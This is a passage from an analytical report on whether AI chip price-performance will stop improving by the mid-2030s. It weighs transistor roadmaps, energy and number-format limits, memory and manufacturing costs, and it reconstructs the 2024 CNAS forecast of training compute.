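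The roadmap also depends on a new kind of transistor. According to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, the current design should last until A10. From about A7, chipmakers would probably start stacking the two types of transistor that a logic circuit needs instead of placing them side by side. If stacking proves too difficult or expensive, the later rows of the table are too optimistic.

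Manufacturers' nearer-term plans are similar. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's GPUs, expects A14 to fit just over 20 percent more logic into a given area than N2, with production starting in 2028. TSMC (2026) also announced A13, which will save another 6 percent of area in 2029. Together, these steps would raise density by about 30 percent in the four years after N2 entered production. If the process names described actual dimensions, the shrink from 2 nm to 1.3 nm would more than double density.

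AI chips will mostly use a separate series of nodes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC will offer a new node for AI and other heavy computing every two years. A16, the next in that series, is 7 to 10 percent denser than an improved version of N2, and TSMC now lists it for 2027 instead of 2026. A12 follows in 2029, but TSMC hasn't published its density.

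NVIDIA doesn't adopt the newest node immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 GPU, is made on a 3 nm process, although TSMC's newer N2 process is already in production. NVIDIA can therefore still move to a few newer nodes that TSMC has finished or scheduled, and an end to shrinking would affect AI chips a few years after it affected the most advanced factories.

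Any particular end date deserves some scepticism, because engineers have pushed it back before. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is the chip industry's shared forecast. Its 2016 white paper projected that basic dimensions would shrink more slowly and level off around 2024. The 2022 edition, which Epoch AI quotes, put this around 2028. In imec's 2026 plans, gate spacing stops falling at the A10 node, around 2030.

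The 2016 forecast was more accurate about gate spacing than this suggests. TSMC's 3 nm node of 2023 already had a spacing of 45 nm, and imec expects 42 nm in 2030, a fall of 7 percent in about seven years. The spacing has nearly levelled off, and most of the remaining improvement comes from shorter cells.

Printing is another possible limit. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and it's hard to print details much smaller than the light's wavelength. Constantin reports that Paolo Gargini, who chaired the IRDS, predicted this method would reach its limit around 2029. But TSMC plans to make all its nodes through 2029 with the type of machine it uses today, which can print details down to about 13 nm. Intel has already installed newer machines that reach 8 nm. So printing probably won't stop transistors from shrinking in 2029, although the newer machines are very expensive.

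Overall, the roadmaps point to a long slowdown that has already begun, with no sudden stop around 2030. They support the model's prediction that shrinking will contribute much less in the 2030s, but not its prediction of full-speed progress until then.

### The ceiling and today's chips

The model also predicts a top speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 130 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴, which is already above the bottom of that range a year before the earliest date for the plateau. The top of the range is 7.7 times Rubin's speed. At the 2.69-year doubling time that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for top GPUs, NVIDIA would reach it in about 2034.

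The speeds below are NVIDIA's ratings in trillions of operations per second, and the 16-bit column is for tensor cores without sparsity.

| GPU | Year | Dies | Transistors | 32-bit speed | 32-bit speed per die | 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 54 billion | 19.5 | 19.5 | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 billion | 67 | 67 | 989 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2 | 208 billion | 80 | 40 | 2,500 |
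| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 billion | 130 | 65 | 4,000 |

Rubin passed 10¹⁴ partly because NVIDIA now sells two dies as one GPU. Each die is slightly slower at 32-bit arithmetic than the H100 was four years earlier. Judging by this measure alone, one might think chip progress ended in 2022.

NVIDIA put the extra transistors to other uses. From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors rose 4.2-fold and 16-bit speed rose 4.0-fold, while 32-bit speed did not quite double. AI developers train mainly on tensor cores, which the model leaves out. Rubin's tensor cores are about 31 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as its ordinary cores are with 32-bit numbers, and about 270 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to how fast a chip can train an AI system.

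Rubin also undermines the assumption that designers will keep reducing the number of transistors per core. NVIDIA says the chip has 224 blocks of cores. If each block has 128 cores, as in Blackwell, Rubin has 28,672 cores and nearly 12 million transistors per core, up from about 8 million in the A100 in 2020. The number has risen because the transistor total includes tensor cores and memory circuits as well as the ordinary cores.

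With the same core count and a process size of 3 nm, the fitted equation predicts 9.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for Rubin, which is 28 percent too low. Clock speed, the number of steps a core performs each second, probably explains the difference. Each core can do two operations per step, so Rubin's rating implies about 2.3 billion steps per second, compared with 1.4 billion for the A100. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left clock speed out of the equation because it had barely risen for years. A 28 percent error is still fairly small for an equation fitted to data that end in 2021, but the kind of speed it predicts has become less relevant to AI.

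The ceiling is also uncertain because it depends on what counts as one GPU. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that future GPUs would be about the same size as those of 2022. Using a rule of thumb that performance grows with the square root of a processor's complexity, they argued that even ten times the die area would make a GPU only about 3.2 times as fast. Their own equation gives a much larger gain of 8.3 times for ten times as many cores. By 2028, TSMC plans to produce packages that hold about ten large compute dies. Ten dies as fast as Rubin's would reach 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s without any further shrinking. As with Blackwell's two dies, though, adding dies would do little to improve speed per dollar.

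For price-performance, it is more useful to compare the roadmaps with growth in transistors per die. An H100 die has 80 billion transistors and a Rubin die has 168 billion, or roughly 20 percent more each year, and both dies are close to the maximum printable size. On imec's roadmap, density grows about half as fast. If 16-bit speed continues to follow the number of transistors, each new generation will gain less from manufacturing than the last few did, and designers will have to make up the difference in other ways.

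### An error in the units

Epoch AI also converted the ceiling into computation per dollar, but its published figure of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar is wrong because that range is the computation per GPU. Over three years, or about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, a GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² operations, and one running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²³. These totals must be divided by the price of the GPU to give FLOP per dollar.

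In an appendix, Scharre repeats the numbers as 10²² to 10²³ FLOP/s per dollar, which turns an amount of computation into a speed and makes the error far larger. At that rate, one dollar's worth of hardware could repeat GPT-4's training run in at most 35 minutes.

Assuming a price of $30,000 per GPU, the corrected figures are:

| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one GPU | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
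| Computation by one GPU in three years | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Speed per dollar | 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s |
| Computation per dollar | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

GPT-4's training run achieved about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which was already within the corrected range. OpenAI could reach that figure because it wasn't limited to 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores. So even with the right units, the ceiling can't be used as a limit on the cost of training.

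Neither mistake affects Scharre's projections of training compute. The slowdown in the CNAS report uses only the dates 2027 and 2035, and its final level of price-performance comes from the pace of improvement before and during the slowdown.

Scharre describes these dates as the years when price-performance would stop improving, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast speed and did not model prices. Scharre's description therefore assumes that price-performance and speed would stop improving at the same time. Price-performance could level off earlier if smaller transistors became too expensive to make, or later if sellers cut their prices after speed had levelled off. Computation per dollar could also grow because, as Epoch AI points out, owners would replace their GPUs less often once new ones were no faster. A GPU that runs for six years instead of three does twice as much computation for the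 same purchase price.

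## What else could slow chip progress, and what could keep it going?

Shrinking transistors is only one way to make computation cheaper. Chip progress could slow while transistors are still shrinking, because of limits on energy, number formats, memory or money. It could also continue after transistors stop shrinking, if engineers find enough other ways to get more computation from the same silicon.

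### Energy per operation

Every operation on a chip turns electricity into heat, so the chip's owner has to pay for the electricity and remove the heat. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the most operations per joule that a chip could ever perform. A joule is the energy used by one watt of power in one second. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's processors.

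Their model adds the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per operation. Ho and colleagues assume that each switch also charges one wire, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its length and V is the voltage. They left out current that leaks through idle transistors, after calculating that it would be negligible.

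| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Minimum energy to store one bit, plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier, up to one with ten times the circuitry |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the expected size or spacing of future transistors |
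| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Chips now run at about 0.7 V |

With every value at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring would each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, allowing about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because when either energy comes out high, it makes up most of the total. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

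An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the ceiling, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a simple multiplier does. This puts the ceiling at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. GPU efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, the 7.7 doublings needed to reach the ceiling would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s.

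If 16-bit speed per watt keeps growing at the 55 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, chips would reach the efficiency ceiling around 2035, though that rate includes the one-time jump from tensor cores. Manufacturing improvements alone raise efficiency much more slowly. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's A14 process will use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed, and it arrives three years later. At that pace efficiency doubles every six or seven years, so gains could slow long before chips reach the ceiling.

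In 4-bit arithmetic, today's chips also have room to improve by more than the factor of 207. NVIDIA's B200 does about 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second on roughly 1,000 watts, or 10¹³ per joule, and the ceiling is 470 times higher. Its 4-bit arithmetic is only four times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, while under the square rule it would be sixteen times as fast.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives a much nearer limit of about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, citing Ho and colleagues among others. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate works out to 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 for a 4-bit one. The B200 already needs only about 100 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, so the nearer limit is hard to believe for short number formats.

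Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, a tenth of its purchase price. If hardware became ten times cheaper per operation but no more energy-efficient, electricity would be half the total cost, and further cuts in hardware prices would reduce that total by less and less. This could plausibly slow improvement in price-performance in the 2040s, but it is a poor reason to expect improvement to stop by 2035.

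In calculating the ceiling, Ho and colleagues also assumed that chips will keep losing the energy stored in their transistors and wires. They left out reversible circuits, which would recover some of that energy but are very hard to build.

### The floor on number formats

Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings. Only two more are possible, to two bits and then to one.

A 4-bit number can already represent very few values. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that adjusts these values to fit the data, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

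NVIDIA showed in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) that 4-bit arithmetic can be enough for most of a training run. Its researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion tokens, once in 4-bit and once in 8-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 percent for the 8-bit model. It did worse on coding, averaging 56.7 against 59.5, though the researchers thought this might be noise. Its error on held-out text was up to about 1.5 percent higher.

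However, the run was only partly 4-bit. The researchers kept the attention calculations and 16 percent of the main layers in 16-bit numbers, and stored the master copy of the parameters in 32-bit. When they put every main layer in 4-bit, training diverged, meaning the error shot up instead of falling.

Better methods have not removed this problem. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best available techniques and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final training error was 0.8 to 1.2 percent above that of full 16-bit training when the last 15 percent of the layers were kept in 16-bit. When all layers were in 4-bit, the smaller model diverged after 300 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues also found that weak methods often looked better than strong ones early on, so results from small experiments with even shorter formats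 may be too optimistic.

The layers that stay in 16-bit reduce the benefit of each further halving of bit width in the other layers. The table assumes that 15 percent of the arithmetic stays in 16-bit and that each halving doubles the speed of the rest. It ignores memory and all other overheads, and its last two rows are hypothetical.

| Format of the other 85 percent | Total speed-up over 16-bit | Gain from the last halving |
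|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 4-bit | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 2-bit | 3.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 1-bit | 4.9 times | 1.3 times |

Lower precision also reduces a model's quality. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) treats this as a reduction in the model's effective number of parameters, and concludes that developers may have to stay at or above 4 bits, because below that models would have to be more than four times larger to compensate. *QuEST* (2025) tested formats from 1 to 8 bits and found that 4 bits gave the best results for a given amount of memory, once a model had enough training data. The theoretical analysis in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) finds that a model's error can keep falling at low precision as long as the model and the training run keep growing, but that added compute then reduces the error more slowly.

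So shorter formats have probably already delivered most of the gains they can bring to peak speeds, but training has yet to benefit as much. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projects that 8-bit training will become standard around 2028, possibly followed by 4-bit. By the simple calculation above, developers who still train in 16-bit can nearly triple their speed on chips they already own by switching to shorter formats. Those gains would arrive during the years when hardware progress fades in Scharre's scenario.

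A forecast in FLOP will overstate them somewhat, because it counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

### Memory

Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth for decades. Constantin cites figures showing that peak chip speed rose 90,000-fold in 20 years while memory bandwidth rose 30-fold. Chips have worked around this by reusing each number many times after fetching it from memory.

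Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which a chip does one square block at a time. Multiplying two blocks that are *b* numbers wide takes 2*b*³ operations and requires fetching 2*b*² numbers, or *b* operations per number fetched. An H100 can do about 590 16-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number from its main memory, so the blocks must be about 590 numbers wide to keep it busy. If arithmetic becomes twice as fast and bandwidth stays the same, the blocks must be twice as wide, which takes four times as much on-chip memory.

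That on-chip memory, called SRAM, has nearly stopped shrinking. Each cell uses six transistors to hold one bit, which must match closely to work reliably. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times denser between the 5 nm and 3 nm processes, while the SRAM cell shrank by 5 percent in one version of the 3 nm process and not at all in the other. On a chip that is half logic and half SRAM, making the logic 1.65 times denser raises overall density by only 25 percent.

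WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) called the historical rate of SRAM scaling "officially dead", though scaling has recovered slightly since. According to LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (2025), TSMC raised SRAM density by 10 percent at N2 by putting up to 512 cells on each shared wire instead of 256, which reduces the space taken up by supporting circuits. TSMC can't repeat this change many times.

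Main memory is hard to shrink because it stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and a capacitor that is too small holds too little charge to read. Manufacturers get more bandwidth by stacking memory chips next to the processor, but this high-bandwidth memory is expensive. Constantin put it at $120 per gigabyte in 2023, against $3 for ordinary memory, and noted that heat makes tall stacks difficult.

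Memory is the only limit in this section that already constrains developers, especially when they run trained models. For training, though, Constantin's 2023 forecast was far too pessimistic. Constantin calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 if bandwidth kept to its trend and developers let the time spent on memory transfers no more than double. By 2025, NVIDIA's researchers were describing frontier training runs of tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP (10²⁴ operations), and a hundred yottaFLOP is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. The forecast probably failed because every extra GPU comes with its own memory, so a developer who buys more chips also gets more bandwidth.

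Software helps too. Constantin describes FlashAttention, which tripled the training speed of GPT-2 by computing part of the model with fewer memory reads and writes. Such gains are hard to predict, and each can be made only once.

### The cost of making chips

Moore's law is usually quoted as a doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, but Gordon Moore's original 1965 observation concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component. By that standard, progress has been poor for some time. Constantin cites estimates that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011. But SemiAnalysis says TSMC's 3 nm process offers about 56 percent more density for a 35 percent higher wafer cost, which makes each transistor roughly 15 percent cheaper. SemiAnalysis still considers this the weakest gain from a major process in over 50 years.

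Prices are now rising too. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to charge 5 to 10 percent more for advanced processes in 2027, plus another 10 to 15 percent for AI and other high-performance customers who want more capacity than they first ordered. *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that chip designers in Taiwan have started to receive notices of increases. A16, TSMC's next process for AI chips, improves density so little that an increase of this size could cancel the whole saving per transistor.

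But wafers are a tiny part of an AI developer's costs. A wafer from a leading process costs very roughly $20,000 and has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's. If half of them work, each working die costs less than $700, and the finished GPU sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A 25 percent increase in wafer prices would add less than $200 to the cost of each GPU.

Memory, packaging and the seller's profit matter much more. Packaging is scarce as well, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC may charge 20% more for CoWoS, the method that joins processor dies and memory into one unit. These increases seem to result from a shortage, so they could reverse when capacity catches up, unlike increases caused by a physical limit.

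### Research effort and the feedback from spending

Chipmakers have kept up the pace by spending more and more on research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. By this measure, research productivity had fallen by about 7 percent a year, so research effort had to grow about as fast to compensate.

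Suppose that effort stopped growing. In a simple model fitted to those numbers, progress is proportional to effort, and each gain in density makes the next one harder. After a decade of flat effort, density's doubling time would rise from two years to about 3.4. Density would increase 14-fold over that decade instead of 32-fold. Progress would slow substantially but not stop, though the model leaves out physical limits, which would slow it further.

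Chip sales pay for much of the research that improves chips. If AI companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, the revenue of chip designers, factories and toolmakers would level off. Their research budgets would probably level off too, and a few years later chips would improve more slowly. Most compute forecasts leave out this effect. They multiply spending by computation per dollar as though the two were independent, although a slowdown in spending would also slow the growth of computation per dollar.

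The size of the effect is uncertain. Phones and other products also fund research, but Tom's Hardware reports that AI and high-performance computing have overtaken phones as a source of TSMC's revenue, so these products offer less protection than they used to. A new manufacturing technique can take around 15 years to get from the laboratory to the factory, so some of the research funded by the current boom will only reach factories in the 2030s. If spending levelled off around 2030, chip progress might not slow for years.

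### Larger packages and stacked chips

TSMC can already make a package with 5.5 times the area of the largest die its machines can print. It plans a package with 14 times that die's area for 2028 and a wafer-sized system with 40 times its area for 2029. These dates could slip again, since in April 2025 TSMC planned the wafer-sized system for 2027.

Large packages shorten the distance between chips, which saves time and energy when they exchange data. But they don't make the silicon cheaper or necessarily solve the memory problem. TSMC's ten-die package for 2028 would have 20 stacks of memory, or two per die. Blackwell has four per die, so each stack would have to be twice as fast to match Blackwell's memory bandwidth per die.

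Light can carry data between chips more efficiently than copper. TSMC planned to start making optical connections inside the chip package in 2026. It says they use half the power of plug-in optical connections and have a tenth of the delay.

Chipmakers can go further by stacking dies on top of each other. Since 2022 AMD has bonded a separate layer of extra SRAM onto some of its processors, which adds memory even though the cells are no longer shrinking. TSMC expects to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029. Stacking logic on logic is harder than stacking memory, because the heat from twice the circuitry has to escape through the same area. Constantin expected 3D designs and packaging to raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, but two layers combined with A14's density gain of about 20 percent would give only about a 2.4-fold increase over N2.

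### Better transistors and specialised circuits

Transistors can improve without getting much smaller. N2 introduced transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides, and according to TSMC (2024), N2 runs 15 percent faster than its predecessor or uses 30 percent less power. A16 will move the power wiring to the back of the chip, where it doesn't compete for space with the signal wires, cutting power use by another 15 to 20 percent. Chipmakers would need several gains of this size in quick succession to match the historical trend.

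Designers could also devote more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI uses. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it does per clock cycle and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. If only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit operations, that is still about ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need. Constantin likewise estimated that specialised chips could bring up to a tenfold gain. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the remaining transistors include the memory and control circuits that keep the multipliers supplied. A chip stripped down for current models could also be useless for later ones.

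### Other kinds of computer

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that calculate, and many send signals only when something changes. This would directly reduce the time and energy spent moving data. The figures below come from Katti and colleagues.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | 33.9 | 15 |
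| SpiNNaker2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| IBM HERMES, low-precision mode | 63.1 | 9.76 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 3,958 | 5.65 |

The best neuromorphic chip is less than three times as efficient as a GPU from 2022, and the B200, a newer GPU, has since closed much of that gap. Most neuromorphic chips also run models trained on GPUs or other ordinary hardware. Katti and colleagues expect the technology to suit robots and sensors first, and think data centres are unlikely to use it alongside GPUs in the near term. Neuromorphic computing therefore has little bearing on training compute before 2035.

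Computing with light is no closer. Optical switches can be extremely fast, but Constantin points out that the channels that carry light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, which means far fewer of them fit on a chip.

### AI-assisted chip design

Google has used AI to arrange circuit blocks on several generations of its TPUs, although other researchers have disputed how much the layouts improved on those from commercial software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of training software by 23 percent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent.

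Savings like these are small. AI could matter far more by adding to research effort, which Bloom and colleagues found chipmakers needed in growing amounts. If AI systems did the work of many additional engineers, that effort could keep rising even with a flat payroll. Designers would benefit first, since they can test most ideas in simulation. Process engineers have to test theirs in the factory, where a wafer can take 20 weeks or more to go through all the steps. AI's effect on chip research is probably the largest uncertainty in any forecast of chip progress for the 2030s, and it points towards faster progress.

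### How earlier predictions turned out

Predictions of the end of Moore's law were already an industry joke around 2000, and transistor density has risen several hundredfold since. Ho and colleagues recall that in the early 2000s the industry projected that leakage current would become the main use of power in processors by the end of the decade. Engineers changed the shape of the transistor, and by 2014 one measurement put leakage at under 2 percent of a processor's energy use.

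Optimists also have a good argument from physics. In 2021 the industry's roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, some 20 times the density of the GPUs then on sale. A block of silicon 30 mm square and 4 mm thick could hold 100 layers at that density, or 90 trillion transistors, about 270 times as many as Rubin. Each transistor would still occupy a space containing billions of atoms. Physics doesn't rule out such a device, but building one would depend on being able to cool it and afford it.

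Developments in the following years gave this view less support. Rubin has only about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, and one of the roadmap's main wiring targets has slipped from 2028 to 2033. Little has been heard lately about several promising replacements for conventional memory, and Intel abandoned the best known of them, 3D XPoint. AI chips still became much faster, largely because designers made them more specialised and used numbers with fewer bits.

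Some trends in chip improvement ended quickly. Until the mid-2000s transistors became faster as they shrank, and then clock speeds stopped rising within a few years. Improvement in main memory slowed sharply around 2010, and improvement in SRAM did the same a decade later. Price-performance kept improving each time because engineers found another source of gains, such as more cores or tensor cores. For that improvement to stop completely by 2035, as in Scharre's excursion, the remaining sources would all have to run out at about the same time. A slowdown that lasts for years, with occasional jumps, fits the evidence better.

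## How was the 2024 CNAS excursion built, and what did it find?

The CNAS projection differs from the baseline in two ways: chips stop improving by 2035, and training budgets grow more and more slowly. Scharre charts each change but does not calculate how much of the final shortfall each one causes, though the published numbers are detailed enough to do so.

### The baseline

The projection starts from GPT-4 in 2022, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a cost of $50 million. In the baseline, compute doubles every 7.0 months and cost every 9.7 months, so after *t* years:

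compute = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 2^(12*t* ÷ 7.0)

cost = $50 million × 2^(12*t* ÷ 9.7)

By 2036, after 168 months, compute has doubled 24 times, a factor of about 17 million, and cost has doubled 17.3 times, a factor of about 164,000. The training run costs $8 trillion.

Scharre had to infer how fast costs grew and arrived at 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's later *How Much Does It Cost to Train Frontier AI Models* found the same rate after estimating the hardware and energy costs of 45 frontier models.

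The growth rate of compute is less settled. Scharre uses 3.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 4- to 5-fold in June 2024. Much of the difference may come from two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes them as atypical, but reports that including them would lower the recent rate to 3.3-fold. Over the eight years to 2030, growth of 4.5-fold a year would give about 12 times as much compute as Scharre's baseline.

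The faster rate is hard to reconcile with the cost estimate, though. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and costs grew 2.4-fold, computation per dollar must have risen by almost 90 percent a year, far above any long-run trend for chips. Scharre's 3.3-fold rate fits both the cost estimate and the chip trend.

### Slower growth in spending

Scharre assumed that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if it expected a big enough payoff. He based this on what such companies already spent on other things. TSMC's capital expenditure was $36 billion in 2022 and Meta's was $32 billion, and Meta had put $36 billion into its metaverse research over about four years. Government spending on the Apollo programme reached a similar scale, peaking at about $25 billion a year in 2022 dollars.

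On the baseline, training costs pass $20 billion around 2029. Scharre thought it unlikely that spending would race up to a limit and stop dead, so the constrained projection makes the doubling time longer each year:

cost doubling time after *t* years = 9.7 + 1.5*t* months

Costs double every 17 months by 2027, every 26 months by 2033 and every 31 months by 2036. Scharre does not print a formula for the cost itself, but it follows from the doubling time. Costs go through 12 ÷ (9.7 + 1.5*t*) doublings per year at time *t*, and adding these up from 2022 gives:

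number of doublings = 8 × ln(1 + 0.155*t*)

For 2036, this works out to 9.2 doublings, or a factor of 595, and a cost of $30 billion. The formula is a reconstruction, but it matches all five costs that Scharre published.

In the baseline, every tenfold increase in cost takes 2.7 years. With the taper, the first tenfold increase takes 3.3 years, the next takes 5.0 and the one after that takes 7.6. Growth is therefore no longer exponential under the taper, and cost rises roughly as a fixed power of time.

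### Slower growth in chips

In Epoch AI's model of GPU speed, progress stops abruptly, at a date that ranges from 2027 to 2035 across simulations. Scharre instead treated that range as a gradual decline, with improvement starting to slow in 2027 and ending by 2035.

This is reasonable as an average, though no single future in the model follows it. If chip improvement is equally likely to end in any year from 2027 to 2035, the share of futures in which chips are still improving falls in a straight line over those eight years, and so does the average rate of improvement.

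Scharre doesn't publish the rate of improvement for each year, but says the final level is about the same as if progress had stopped abruptly in 2031. The yearly rates can be recovered by dividing the growth in compute by the growth in cost. In this reconstruction, the compute figures come from Scharre's table for the constrained case and the costs come from the formula above, all expressed as multiples of their 2022 values.

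| Year | Growth in compute | Growth in cost | Implied chip gain | Chip gain on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | 124 | 24 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2030 | 905 | 87 | 10.4 | 14 |
| 2033 | 3,860 | 247 | 15.6 | 38 |
| 2036 | 10,000 | 595 | 16.8 | 102 |

Until 2027, chips deliver 39 percent more computation per dollar each year. The annual gain then averages about 26 percent until 2030, 14 percent until 2033 and 2 or 3 percent until 2036.

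If the rate of improvement fell to zero in a straight line from 2027 to 2035, it would average half the normal rate, so those eight years would bring four years' worth of progress. This is equivalent to normal progress that stops at the start of 2031, and would leave chips 19.5 times better than in 2022. The implied figure of 16.8 corresponds to a stop in mid-2030, so Scharre's schedule must fall slightly faster than a straight line, though the difference is too small to matter here.

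### The results

Scharre's published figures for both cases are below. Effective compute is measured in 2022 FLOP equivalent, and both cases assume that algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every 8.4 months.

| | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, baseline | $280 million | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
| Cost, constrained | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
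| Compute in FLOP, baseline | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 3.5 × 10³² |
| Compute in FLOP, constrained | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 8.1 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Compute relative to GPT-4, baseline | 10 | 380 | 13,000 | 500,000 | 17 million |
| Compute relative to GPT-4, constrained | 9 | 100 | 900 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Effective compute, baseline | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 7.8 × 10³² | 5.4 × 10³⁵ | 3.7 × 10³⁸ |
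| Effective compute, constrained | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁹ | 5.3 × 10³¹ | 4.4 × 10³³ | 2.2 × 10³⁵ |
| Effective compute relative to GPT-4, baseline | 80 | 50,000 | 40 million | 25 billion | 18 trillion |
| Effective compute relative to GPT-4, constrained | 60 | 20,000 | 3 million | 200 million | 10 billion |

In the constrained case, compute still grows about a hundredfold by 2027. It then nearly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030, but growth slows to about 37 percent a year between 2033 and 2036. Almost all of the growth in that later period comes from bigger budgets.

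Better algorithms become the main source of growth in effective compute. Between 2033 and 2036, training compute rises 2.6-fold while algorithmic efficiency rises almost 20-fold. Effective compute increases ten-billionfold by 2036, with a factor of 10,000 coming from more training compute and a factor of about a million from better algorithms.

Scharre's main finding is that, without government money or a breakthrough in chipmaking, training compute could reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's level by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and effective compute about a million times. A slowdown in chip improvement has little effect on this, at least if it starts no earlier than 2027. On Scharre's dates, training compute reaches 1,000 times GPT-4's level in 2028 in the baseline and in 2030 with the spending taper, and slower chips add only about another half a year. By then, three years into the slowdown,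 chips still offer almost three-quarters of the performance per dollar they would have had on the old trend.

The announcement of the study mixed up the two cases. CNAS (2024) said that frontier models would be trained with a million times more effective compute by 2030 "if current trends continue". If they did continue, the increase would be 40-million-fold. The constrained case gives a 3-million-fold increase, which is much closer to the announced figure, but two of the three trends slow down in that case.

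### Separating chips from spending

In 2036 the baseline has about 1,700 times as much compute as the constrained case. Since compute is spending multiplied by computation per dollar, that gap is the product of two smaller ones:

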